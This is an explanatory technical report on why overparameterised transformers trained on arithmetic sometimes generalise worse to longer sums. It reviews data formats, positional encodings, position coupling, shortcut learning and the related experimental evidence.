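# Shortcut learning in overparameterised transformers: why extra capacity can hurt generalisation on algorithmic tasks

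## Length generalisation, data formats and model capacity

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. To study how transformers learn, researchers often train small ones on algorithmic tasks, which have a known step-by-step solution, such as adding two whole numbers. They train the model on short problems and test it on longer ones to measure length generalisation, the ability to answer correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. Larger language models usually perform better, but in some of these experiments a larger transformer did worse on the long problems than a smaller one. One explanation is that a model with more capacity than its task needs can fit the training data with a shortcut, a solution that works on short problems and fails on long ones. To judge that explanation, we need to know how the addition problems are written as input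 and what "more capacity than its task needs" means.

### Training on short sums, testing on long ones

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In arithmetic experiments, a token is usually a single character. After "653 + 49 =", the correct continuation is 7, then 0, then 2, then a token that marks the end. During training, the input contains the correct earlier digits, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) to make the correct next digit more probable. In a test, the model instead appends its own most probable digit to the sequence and predicts the next one from there, so an early mistake can cause errors in later digits.

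The usual score is exact-match accuracy, which counts a problem as correct only if the entire output is correct (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*). A model that is nearly right can therefore score low. If it got each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would solve only about 37% of problems with hundred-digit answers. In tests on 100-digit sums in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024), over 90% of the errors were single-digit mistakes, excluding two runs that failed almost completely.

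New problems of the trained lengths are an in-distribution test, because they come from the same source as the training data. Longer problems are out-of-distribution, and they help test whether a transformer has learned the general algorithm. A transformer applies the same weights to an input of any length, so if those weights carry out the algorithm on 20 digits, they should also do so on 50. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) shows that below a certain training length, which depends on the task, some competing behaviours produce the same outputs, so more short examples cannot distinguish them. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled even with a length in the middle of the range if the training data skipped it, which suggests that they had learned a mapping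 tied to the trained lengths rather than a flexible procedure.

Scale alone does not fix this either. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit sums, could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit sums, however, did carry over to 60 digits.

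### Four ways to write a sum

The same sum can be given to the model in several formats, some of which leave it less to do. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) provides an example.

| Format | 653 + 49 = 702 becomes | Work it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 653 + 49 = 702 | None |
| Zero-padded | 653 + 049 = 0702 | Lining up numbers of unequal length |
| Reversed | 653 + 49 = 207 | Looking ahead for carries |
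| Index-hinted | a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2 | Finding which digits belong together |

Zero-padding gives both numbers the same length, so digits with the same place value are always the same distance apart in problems of a given size. It also fixes the length of the answer.

Reversal deals with carries. In plain order the model must output the 7 first, and that 7 depends on the last digits of both numbers: 3 + 9 makes 12 and carries 1, which turns 5 + 4 into 10 and carries another 1 into the hundreds. With 46 in place of 49 the sum would be 699, and the first digit 6. Lee and colleagues prove the general point. A procedure that outputs the highest digit first needs every digit of both numbers from the start, whereas one that begins with the last digit needs only two digits and a carry at each step. The model can even recover the carry from its own output. If it has just written 0 for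 the tens, and 5 + 4 is 9, then a carry must have come in and another must go out. In their experiments on numbers of up to three digits, accuracy in plain format levelled off at slightly over 85% with 10,000 training examples, while the same model learned reversed addition perfectly from about 2,500. (Some researchers reverse the two operands as well as the answer.)

Index hints are marker tokens placed before the digits. To add the tens digits, for example, the model can look for the letter "c" in both operands instead of working out where those digits are. Zhou, Alon and colleagues regard finding the right digits as the main difficulty in longer sums. The errors support this view, since models trained without hints on up to 10 digits often added digits next to the correct ones when given 11-digit numbers. Hints double the length of the sequence, which according to Cho and colleagues can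 require up to four times the training time and memory, and the model has to output the hints along with the digits. *Number Cookbook* (2024) reports less benefit from hints than earlier work did, and suggests that their effect may depend on interactions with the rest of the set-up.

An easier format makes a simple algorithm available, but the model may not learn it. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers on sums of four numbers and found that the models learned the highest digits first even in reversed format. In that setting, training converged faster with the plain format. Next-token training itself may also encourage shortcuts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes 3-digit addition in which the model had to predict the whole answer without seeing the answer's earlier digits. It needed fewer examples than with ordinary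 training on plain sums, though slightly more than with reversal. This hints that ordinary training produces a "Clever Hans" effect, in which the model relies on the earlier digits it is shown instead of computing the answer. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do sums but read cues from his questioner.

### Positional encodings

A transformer also needs the position of each token, which a positional encoding supplies to attention. Attention is the step in each layer that adds information from earlier tokens to each token, in proportion to scores that the model computes. Four kinds of positional encoding recur in the experiments.

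- Absolute encoding gives each position number a vector of its own and combines it with the token's vector. If the model learns these vectors, those for positions beyond the training length stay untrained unless the training data start at varying positions.
- With no positional encoding (NoPE), the model can still infer order, because each token sees only the tokens before it.
- Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle proportional to position, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens.
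- FIRE adds a learned correction to the score between positions *i* and *j*. The correction is a function of ψ(*i* − *j*) / ψ(max(*L*, *i*)), where ψ grows logarithmically and *L* is a learned threshold. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is, so long inputs do not push it outside a familiar range.

Cho and colleagues' position coupling is a form of absolute encoding that gives digits with the same place value the same position number.

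The choice of positional encoding complicates every length test. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) point out that a model may fail on longer inputs because it hasn't learned the rule or because the inputs contain positions absent from its training data. They kept the input at 256 tokens and changed only the distance over which the model had to copy. RoPE, the industry standard, did worst outside the trained distances, and using no positional encoding did best. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that FIRE did clearly better than no positional encoding on addition with index hints, so the ranking seems to depend on the task and on which encodings are compared.

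Data formats and positional encodings account for much of the progress on length generalisation in addition. In the results listed by *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), models with absolute encoding and reversed answers did not extrapolate at all. Models with no positional encoding and reversed answers extrapolated from 8 digits to 9, and models with FIRE, randomised positions, reversal and index hints extrapolated from 40 to 100. Large ratios of test length to training length are still hard to reach reliably, even with careful tuning of encodings and training, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

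### Capacity and two meanings of "overparameterised"

Capacity is how much a model can represent. Depth is the number of layers, each of which consists of an attention step and a small feed-forward network. The layers run one after another, so depth limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it outputs a token. Width is the length *d* of the vector that represents each token, though the word can also refer to the number of units in the feed-forward network or the number of parallel attention heads. Depth and width largely determine the parameter count. A standard layer has about 12*d*² weights, so doubling the depth doubles the total and doubling the width quadruples it. The model of Lee and colleagues, with six layers and a width of 384, has about 10.6 million weights in its layers.

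Expressive power is the set of functions that a model can compute under some setting of its weights, and it does not depend only on the number of parameters. Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with no positional encoding, however wide, must give the same first output token for "12 + 34 =" and "21 + 34 =", even though the answers are 46 and 55, because the two prompts contain the same tokens and end with the same one. They calculate that such a model can get at most 6.2% of 3-digit sums right. With position coupling, one layer with two attention heads can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(*d*−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where *d* is the width. At a width of 64, that is more than eight million digits. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

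A model can be overparameterised in two senses. It may have more parameters than it needs to fit the training examples. For example, a model with 10.6 million parameters trained on 10,000 sums has over a thousand parameters per sum, and could fit them in many ways. Or it may have surplus capacity, meaning more expressive power than the simplest correct solution needs, as when a six-layer model learns a task for which one layer is enough.

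A model can have more parameters than training examples without having spare layers, and vice versa. Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer model of width 512 on a million sums. It has more than three million weights but no spare layer. A six-layer model trained on an unlimited stream of new sums eventually trains on more examples than it has parameters, but it still has spare layers. The explanation this report examines concerns surplus capacity, so comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples cannot alone confirm or refute it.

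### Memorisation and shortcuts

Memorisation means storing individual training examples instead of computing their answers by a rule. It can lower training error only when examples repeat. There are nearly 10^60 pairs of 30-digit numbers, so a model trained on fresh random pairs will practically never see the same pair twice. Cho and colleagues instead used a fixed set of a million sums. They trained for 50,000 steps of 1,000 examples each, so each sum appeared about fifty times, and memorisation could in principle have lowered the training error. But a model that had only memorised these sums would do badly on an in-distribution test, because stored answers don't help with new sums.

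A shortcut is harder to detect than overfitting. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an overfitted solution as one that works only on the training examples, and a shortcut as one that also works on new examples from the same source. Only the intended solution still works when the source changes. Unlimited fresh data therefore offers no protection against a shortcut that fits every example. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues taught a transformer to count from one number to another, drawing new examples for every training step. When the training sequences varied in length, the model generalised to about double the training length. When they were all the same length, it did not generalise at all, because a rule such as "stop after a fixed number of tokens" fits those data perfectly.

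Addition in plain order also has a shortcut, which is to check only a few places ahead for a carry. A carry passes through a place only if the two digits there sum to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits, so a rule that looks just three places ahead will go wrong on fewer than one digit in a thousand. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested for this shortcut with sums such as 381 + 619 = 1000, where the carry runs the whole length of the number. With index hints, models trained in either order generalised to longer random sums. On the long carries, models trained on reversed addition still generalised well, but those trained on plain addition failed completely. Their performance recovered when the training data contained carry chains of every length, as one would expect if they had relied on a limited look-ahead that the new data ruled out.

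Some of the theory uses the word "shortcut" in a different sense. For Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut is a decision rule that rests on a misleading regularity in the data, such as recognising cows by the grass around them or telling stars from moons by their position in the picture. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use the word for a parallel computation that replaces a step-by-step one, with far fewer layers than the input has steps. For example, a model can decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1, or by counting all the 1s at once and checking whether the total is odd. Counting is a valid method, but it becomes a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense if the model has learned which totals are odd only for those that were common in training, as Liu and colleagues suspect of their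 own models. Below, "shortcut" without qualification means a solution that fits the training distribution but is not the general algorithm and fails outside that distribution.

### Implicit bias

If both a shortcut and the general algorithm fit the data, the data alone don't determine which one the model learns. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. It is one part of what Geirhos and colleagues call inductive bias, which also includes the architecture, the training data and the loss function. They cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find simple functions.

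What counts as simple is less clear. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues propose to measure simplicity by program length in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations mirror what a transformer layer can do. They conjecture that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training set. Henry and colleagues instead model training as drawing weights at random until a setting fits the data, which favours functions that many settings compute. Neither preference guarantees that the model learns the general algorithm. In plain-order addition, for example, looking three places ahead may well be simpler than handling every carry.

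Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so an extra layer can output zeros and leave its input unchanged. A deeper model can therefore represent anything a shallower one of the same width can, including the correct solution. If extra depth hurts generalisation, the cause must be which solution training finds, which is why Cho and colleagues suspect a "bad implicit bias" in deeper models on simple tasks.

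## The observation that easier formats slightly hurt a larger model

Cho and colleagues base their suspicion of deeper models on two comparisons. In one, models with six layers did worse than models with one to five. In the other, they gave a small and a large model the same sums in six formats, and the small model did better only in the two easiest. They suggest that the larger model learned a shortcut, but they inferred this from its accuracy and did not find a shortcut inside the model. Several of their other results and a follow-up study also make this explanation less convincing.

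### How position coupling numbers the digits

The method starts from the padded format with a reversed answer, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 2070. Each token then gets a position number:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The tens digits 5, 4 and 0 all have the number 7, so the model can find the digits it needs by matching numbers. The plus and equals signs have the number 9 because they are next to a digit numbered 8. The padding zero at the end of the answer has the number 5, which no digit in the question shares. The start and end tokens have the number 0.

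The starting number, 6 in this example, is arbitrary. In training, Cho and colleagues draw it at random for every sum, so that even short sums train the vectors for high position numbers. In tests they keep it fixed. They set the highest position number to 202, and a 200-digit sum uses all 202, so they could not test longer sums.

Position coupling avoids the extra tokens that index hints add, but numbering the tokens requires knowing the task's structure in advance. McLeish and colleagues independently developed almost the same method, called Abacus, and used it in models with 16 layers.

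### Training and testing

In the main experiments, Cho and colleagues trained models to add two numbers of 1 to 30 digits each. They drew each number's length at random, then drew a number of that length. For the main tests, they used two numbers of equal length, up to 200 digits. They ran each setting eight times, combining two data seeds with four seeds for the starting weights and training process, and reported the median exact-match accuracy. They counted a model as generalising to a given length if this median was above 95%.

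By that standard, one-layer models with four heads (attention steps that run in parallel within a layer) generalised to 70 digits when trained on up to 10, to 135 when trained on up to 20, and to the maximum of 200 when trained on up to 30. In a separate experiment, a one-layer model trained on up to 160 digits did well on 500. Six-layer models trained on up to 30 digits reached only about 34 with either no positional encoding or absolute encoding with a random start. Index hints extended this to at most 50.

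In the experiment on training lengths, the researchers kept the saved version of each model that had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. This favours the models, although they never trained on such sums. If the researchers did the same in the other comparisons, the scores on long sums, including those of the six-layer models, also come from versions selected this way.

### One to six layers

The models in the depth comparison all had eight heads, a width of 1,024, and the same learning rate and number of training steps. The one-layer and six-layer models had about 10.5 million and 63 million weights in their layers, respectively. This range is fairly narrow compared with that of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, whose models had 2 million to 268 million parameters.

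| Layers | Median accuracy on 200-digit sums |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% |
| 2 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 98.0% |
| 4 | 97.6% |
| 5 | 95.6% |
| 6 | 68.3% |

The differences among the first five are probably noise, because one-layer, four-head models with the standard format have medians of 95.4%, 95.7% and 97.7% in three of the paper's comparisons. The six-layer result is well outside that range. Cho and colleagues call the deterioration slight, which is true per digit. The padded answer to a 200-digit sum has 201 digits, so if errors were independent, an accuracy of 68.3% would mean about two wrong digits in a thousand, and 95.6% about two in ten thousand.

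The pattern does not fit well with an explanation based on surplus capacity. One layer is enough for this task, so a two-layer model has one spare layer and a five-layer model has four, yet neither did worse than the one-layer model. The harm appears all at once at six layers, whereas one would expect it to build up gradually if spare layers encouraged shortcuts. The comparison stops at six layers, so it is unclear whether deeper models would do worse still.

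The six-layer runs also varied widely, which the median does not show. Half of the eight runs scored 68.3% or less on 200-digit sums, but the best run at each length was near perfect up to 200 digits. Cho and colleagues report these maximum accuracies to allow comparison with Zhou, Alon and colleagues, who had reported maxima. Training can therefore find a good solution in a six-layer model, but it often did not, at least with these settings.

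Eight runs per depth is a small sample when results vary this much. If each run had a 30% chance of failing at every depth, at least four of eight runs would fail in about one set in five, so one low median among six depths would not be surprising. The shallower models may well fail less often than that, but their medians alone do not establish it.

### Six formats

The second comparison involves a one-layer model with four heads and a six-layer model with eight. Cho and colleagues trained both with position coupling on sums of up to 30 digits, with and without padding, and with three ways of ordering the digits. These are the median accuracies on 200-digit sums:

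| Format | 1 layer, 4 heads | 6 layers, 8 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0% | 57.6% |
| Answer reversed | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All numbers reversed | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Padded | 5.6% | 58.2% |
| Padded, answer reversed | 97.7% | 68.3% |
| Padded, all numbers reversed | 96.7% | 92.2% |

The small model is nearly perfect with both padding and reversal but fails almost completely with only one. The large model does better than the small one in the four harder formats, by a wide margin in three, but worse in the two easiest. The number of heads is unlikely to explain why the ranking changes, because the one-layer model with eight heads in the depth comparison also scored 95.3%.

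Cho and colleagues say that adding padding and reversal slightly hurts the larger model, but the results at 200 digits only partly support this. Padding and reversing the answer together raised the large model's accuracy from 57.6% in the plain format to 68.3%. The one clear loss came from adding padding when the answer was already reversed, which lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 68.3%. Padding raised accuracy from 13.8% to 92.2% when all the numbers were reversed, and made almost no difference on plain sums.

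The larger model's advantage over the smaller one disappears in the easiest formats, but the data do not show that easier formats generally hurt the larger model. Much of the change comes from the small model, whose score rises from nearly zero to nearly 100%. That rise does not depend on whether the large model learned a shortcut. Only the remaining gap, 29 points in one format and under 5 in the other, needs further explanation.

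The 26-point loss from padding is puzzling because padding hardly changes the test. Both numbers in a 200-digit test sum already have 200 digits, so padding only adds a zero to the answer when the highest digits produce no carry. The loss must therefore come mostly from what the models learned in training, where the two numbers usually differ in length. On average the longer one has about 20 digits and the shorter about 10, so padding fills about half the places of the shorter number with zeros. A method that works well on such sums may work less well when every place holds a real digit, but we can't tell from the accuracies whether the six-layer models learned such a method.

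### The proposed shortcut

To explain the format results, the researchers hypothesise that the larger model may have learned a shortcut because its expressive power was too strong "relative to the problem's complexity". They similarly hypothesise that the depth results come from a bias of deeper models towards shortcuts on simple tasks. They call for a theory of why large models would have this bias on "low-complexity tasks".

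However, Cho and colleagues do not identify the shortcut. Low accuracy on long sums shows that a model has failed to generalise, but it can fail for other reasons. A more specific test could have helped, like the long carry chains that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used to test for a limited look-ahead. Cho and colleagues do not similarly predict which sums the six-layer model should get wrong.

They examined the attention patterns of only one model, which had one layer and two heads and was trained on sums of up to five digits. Its patterns closely resembled those in their proof that a single layer can add very long numbers. This is good evidence that ordinary training can find something like the general algorithm in a small model, but it doesn't show what the six-layer models had learned.

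### Why one layer is enough

The proof constructs the weights of a one-layer transformer with two heads that adds correctly when the sums have coupled positions. The first 17 entries of each token's vector hold the digit and some working space. The other 2*P* entries encode position, with *P* for the token's own position number and *P* for the next one up, so the width is *d* = 2*P* + 17. Each position number is written in a form of binary that uses 1 and −1, so *P* entries can distinguish 2^*P* positions. The maximum length of the sums it can add therefore grows exponentially with the width.

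Attention finds a position by multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The total is *P* if the lists are identical and at most *P* − 2 otherwise. Multiplying all the totals by a large constant *M* widens this gap enough that attention puts nearly all its weight on the matches.

In the example, suppose the model has written the first two digits of the reversed answer, 2 and 0, and must now produce the 7.

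1. The current token is the 0 in the tens place, with position number 7. The first head looks for digits with the number one lower, which belong to the hundreds place. It finds 6 and 0 and adds them to get 6.
2. The second head looks for tokens with the same number as the current one. It finds the tens digits 5 and 4 and the 0 that the model has just written.
3. The feed-forward network uses these to work out whether the tens produced a carry. If the two digits are *a* and *b* and the answer's digit is *c*, then *a* + *b* − *c* is 9 or 10 when there is a carry and −1 or 0 when there is none. Here 5 + 4 − 0 = 9, so there is a carry.
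4. The network adds the carry to the 6 and outputs 7.

Attention computes averages, not sums, so both heads also attend to the start token, which has the value 0. The construction then scales the average back up. The feed-forward network needs only 82 hidden units, however long the numbers are. In their conference slides, Cho and colleagues give a maximum length of about 2.26 × 10^74 digits for a width of 512.

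The construction leaves out the normalisation steps of a real transformer. It also works in deeper models, because the extra layers can leave their input unchanged, so a lack of expressive power cannot explain the six-layer result.

The proof also suggests how a model that hasn't learned a shortcut could still fail on long sums. As the number of tokens grows, more attention goes to the wrong ones unless the gap between the scores of matching and non-matching tokens grows too. For a sequence of *N* tokens, the proof guarantees a correct result if the gap is at least ln *N* + 6. A 30-digit sum has 94 tokens in this format and a 200-digit sum has 604, so the gap that guarantees a correct result rises from about 10.5 to 12.4. A trained model could use the right method with a gap that is large enough for 30 digits but too small for 200, and make occasional errors on long sums, much as the six-layer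 models did. This doesn't explain why six layers would be worse than five, but it means that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from an imprecise version of the general algorithm.

### Tasks on which more layers helped

Cho and colleagues also tested depth on the addition of three numbers. They trained models with one to three layers on numbers of up to 40 digits, with four runs per setting, and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. The one-layer models kept some of their ability up to 100 digits, but the three-layer models varied least between seeds and generalised furthest by the 95% standard, to 90 digits. The researchers say the one-layer proof extends to three numbers with small changes. Two of the three layers were therefore surplus capacity, and here they made training more reliable.

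In their experiments, models needed at least two layers to multiply a long number by a two-digit number. One-layer models failed even on the training data, whereas models with two or more layers generalised to longer numbers. The middle digits of the product depend on several digits of both numbers, but each digit of the product shares its position number with at most two digits in the question. The researchers construct a two-layer solution with ten heads in total. The first layer identifies the ones and tens digits of the short number, and the second collects them along with the relevant digits of the long number. At width *d*, this works for long numbers of up to 2^⌊(*d*−34)/6⌋ − 3 digits. They believe that no one-layer model could do the task, but they haven't proved it.

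How many layers a model needs also depends on how it gets information about position. With index hints, one-layer models stayed near zero accuracy on ordinary two-number addition even in training, so the researchers used six layers. A model with index hints has to work out which hint belongs to which digit, while position coupling puts the digit and its position information in the same vector. Whether a six-layer model has surplus capacity for addition therefore depends on the input format and positional encoding as well as the arithmetic.

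A 12-layer model also generalised to longer sums when the researchers combined position coupling with RoPE. Trained on sums of up to 40 digits, it did much better on sums of up to 100 digits than plain RoPE, which failed as soon as the sums became longer than those in training. The researchers did not test a shallower model with the same encoding, so a smaller one might have done better still. Their experiments on copying and reversing sequences and on generating Minesweeper boards also lacked a comparison between depths. One-layer models trained to copy and reverse sequences of up to 40 digits were near perfect on 300. A four-layer model trained on Minesweeper boards up to 9 squares wide was about 90% accurate at a width of 14.

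### The follow-up study

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) later tested depth more broadly in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*. They trained models to add a varying number of numbers. The model writes its running totals on a scratchpad before giving the final answer. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes the totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed, as 000, 750, 501 and 102. Each token has two position numbers, one for its place value and one for which number in the sum it belongs to.

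Each step now involves only the latest total and the next number, so the computation stays simple however many numbers there are. The researchers prove that one layer with four heads is enough to add the digits, detect carries, and recognise when each total and the whole answer should end. The required width grows only logarithmically with how many numbers there are and how long they are.

They trained models on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and tested them on up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits. The largest problems require the model to produce 1,023 correct tokens in a row. They compared 12 combinations of one, two, four or six layers with two, four or eight heads, and took the median of six runs for each.

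Models with one layer and two heads did worst. They could handle more numbers than in training, but failed as soon as the numbers became longer. The other 11 combinations of layers and heads did much better. Two layers with two heads reached at least 90.0% for every length and number of operands, whereas six layers with eight heads fell as low as 67.8%. But Cho and colleagues found no overall trend with either layers or heads across the 12 combinations, so this comparison alone does not show that larger models generalise less well. The best number of heads changed with the number of layers, and vice versa, which they suspect was due to randomness in training.

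This weakens the original observation, because the six-layer, eight-head model has the same dimensions in both studies and one layer is enough for both tasks. If surplus layers regularly led to shortcuts, accuracy should have tended to fall from two layers to six. However, the follow-up is not a direct replication, because its task is different and the scratchpad may make the model less likely to learn shortcuts.

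Padding was the only change meant to make the format easier that clearly hurt the larger model on two-number addition. In the first study, removing it from sums with a reversed answer raised the accuracy of six-layer models from 68.3% to 94.5%. In the follow-up, however, padding helped six-layer models add many numbers. They did moderately worse when Cho and colleagues removed it from the scratchpad format.

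Six-layer models also did well on a simpler task, parity (telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s). With a scratchpad that records the parity after each bit, every step combines just two bits. Models with eight heads and position coupling were near perfect on strings of up to 100 bits, well beyond the training lengths. Surplus capacity did not prevent length generalisation on this very low-complexity task, although the test counted only the final bit of the answer and there was no comparison with shallower models.

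Cho and colleagues also trained the 63-million-parameter model on sets of between 20,000 and 10 million examples and found that set size had no significant effect on performance. Parameters per example fell from over 3,000 to about 6 across that range, so having far more parameters than examples does not seem to matter here.

The size of each head mattered in shallow models. A one-layer model with eight heads did worse than one with four, but its heads were smaller because the same total size was divided among more of them. Doubling the size of each head improved the eight-head model, and halving it made the four-head model worse. The researchers also trained one-layer, four-head models with widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Performance differed considerably, even though the small widths are expressive enough for the task according to the proof. The researchers conclude that a larger width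 is crucial because it makes the solution easier to find during training.

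## The view that surplus capacity makes shortcuts available

If surplus capacity causes failures on long inputs, training must produce the general algorithm less often in a larger model, even though the model can still represent it. The simplest explanation would be that a larger model can compute functions that a smaller one cannot, and some of these match the general algorithm on every short training example but differ from it on longer inputs. Implicit bias may then favour one of these shortcuts.

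### Two rules that agree on short strings

Suppose a model must tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and it trains on all 14 strings of one to three bits. Rule A starts from "even" and switches at every 1. Rule B also starts from "even" but switches only at 1s in the first three positions. Both rules give the right answer for all 14 strings. For 0001, rule A correctly gives "odd", but rule B gives "even".

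Whether a model can learn rule B depends on its capacity. A very small model might have one on/off setting that determines whether a 1 causes a switch, whatever its position. The training strings force that setting to "on", which gives rule A. A larger model might have a separate setting for each position, and the training strings then fix only the first three. On strings of up to ten bits, seven settings remain open, so 128 rules fit the training data, and only one of them is always right. A model that could give any answer to any string could answer the 16 four-bit strings in 65,536 ways.

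Whether the larger model generalises depends on what training does to the open settings. If they keep their random starting values, the model has a 1 in 128 chance of handling all ten-bit strings correctly. If training favours the same setting everywhere, the model learns rule A and its extra capacity does no harm.

The shortcut in this example needs more capacity than the general rule, and the argument works only for shortcuts of that kind, such as a separate procedure for each length or a table of stored cases. It probably does not apply to the limited look-ahead for carries in plain addition, since a small model could learn that too. A preference for simple solutions would steer a large model away from shortcuts that need more capacity, so the argument also needs a reason why training would sometimes produce them.

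### Following a misleading feature and memorising the exceptions

Research on image recognition offers such a reason. Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied why a larger model can do worse on minority groups even as its average test error improves. In one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the right answer in most of the data but does not determine it. The minority groups are waterbirds in front of land and landbirds in front of water.

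A small model cannot store individual pictures, so if the training procedure gives extra weight to the minority groups, the model can fit them only by learning to recognise the birds. A large model can classify most pictures by their background and memorise the few exceptions. It then fits the training set perfectly but fails on new pictures of waterbirds on land.

Recognising the birds also requires some memorisation, because some birds are hard to tell apart. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours whichever solution requires memorising fewer examples. The harm from larger models therefore depends on how small the minority groups are and how clear the spurious feature is. They reduced this harm by discarding majority examples, which made the minority groups a larger share of the data. The standard remedy of giving minority examples more weight failed in large models.

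A model could also do arithmetic with a simple rule and a list of exceptions. When adding random 20-digit numbers in plain order, for example, it could look only three places ahead for a carry and assume there is none if those places don't determine it. This rule gets about 0.8% of sums wrong, or 8,000 in a million. A large model could follow the rule and memorise the 8,000 exceptions, whereas a small one would have to learn more about carries to fit them.

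This explanation fits Cho and colleagues' six-layer models less well. Their depth comparison used reversed answers, so a limited look-ahead would not have helped. Memorised exceptions also seem unlikely, because the follow-up study found similar results with larger training sets, in which each example repeats less often.

Later research on spurious features supports the memorisation part of the mechanism. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorised exceptions to a small set of neurons, the individual units of a network. Interfering with these neurons substantially lowered accuracy on minority examples but hardly affected accuracy on majority examples.

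The effect of size is less settled. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes the relationship between overparameterisation and robustness as "incompletely understood". It contrasts Sagawa and colleagues' finding with another in which overparameterisation made models more robust to natural changes in the data. According to the theory in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), error on a minority group can peak at different model sizes, depending on the ratio of features to training examples, rather than rising steadily as the model grows.

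Model size can also affect how much a model relies on a spurious feature even when it memorises no exceptions. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For example, suppose the answer equals a feature *x*, and a second feature *y* has correlation *α* with *x*. Both features have variance 1, and the penalty is *λ* times the sum of the squared weights. With unlimited data, the best weight on *y* is *αλ* / ((1 + *λ*)² − *α*²). This is zero without a penalty, but about 0.14 when *α* = 0.8 and *λ* = 0.1, because spreading the weight over two correlated features reduces the sum of the squared weights.

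Bombari and Mondelli also prove that a simple overparameterised model behaves like linear regression with a penalty that depends on how many parameters the model has. In such a model, size changes the implicit bias as well as the range of available solutions. They prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error leaves the model partly reliant on the spurious feature. Tuning a transformer on short sums might likewise favour a shortcut, although their proofs do not cover transformers.

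### A tiny model that solved sums it had not seen

The most direct evidence from arithmetic comes from Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*. They trained transformers on 196 of the 200 possible single-digit addition and subtraction problems, leaving out the four that combine 5 and 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5). They then tested each model ten times on each of those four problems, sampling the answers from the model's output probabilities.

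| Layers | Width | Parameters | Initial learning rate | Held-out answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1,460 | 0.01 | 40 of 40 |
| 1 | 28 | 5,260 | 0.01 | 0 of 40 |
| 1 | 56 | 19,940 | 0.01 | 0 of 40 |
| 6 | 384 | 10.63 million | 0.00001 | 0 of 40 |

All four models solved the problems they had trained on. Barron and White conclude that a small model has to learn the structure of the task because it cannot store all the answers, while a larger one memorises them. In a separate test, the smallest model learned only 8.2% of 50 facts about capital cities and the others learned all 50, so the models differ in how much they can store.

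The comparison among the three one-layer models is fairly well controlled because they all had the same learning rate (the size of each weight update). Doubling the width from 14 to 28 turned complete success into complete failure. The pattern also held when Barron and White gave all the models the same regularisation (the settings that discourage overfitting). The largest model is harder to interpret because it also had more layers, more heads and a learning rate a thousand times lower. It still failed when trained for 1.5 million steps, but that run used an even lower learning rate.

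The forty attempts cover only four problems, two of which are the same sum in a different order, so they are weaker evidence than they sound. Barron and White report one result per model size in each condition, so the effect of the seed is unknown. They also tested each model every 250 steps and reported its best score on an evaluation that included the held-out problems. The smallest model reached a perfect score several times during training but did not keep it throughout. Reporting the best score therefore makes it look more reliable than it was, but cannot explain why the larger models scored zero, since they were tested just as often.

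The training set is also tiny, at 196 problems, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Lee and colleagues' model, which has the same depth and width as the largest model here, learned to solve new sums when it had a few thousand examples.

The held-out problems were also no longer than the training problems. When Barron and White tested the smallest model on numbers up to 19, excluding problems with only single-digit numbers, it got 0% of additions and 4.75% of subtractions right. It had filled in four missing single-digit answers without learning a general method of adding. Barron and White did not report this test for the larger models, so the experiment does not show whether model size affects length generalisation.

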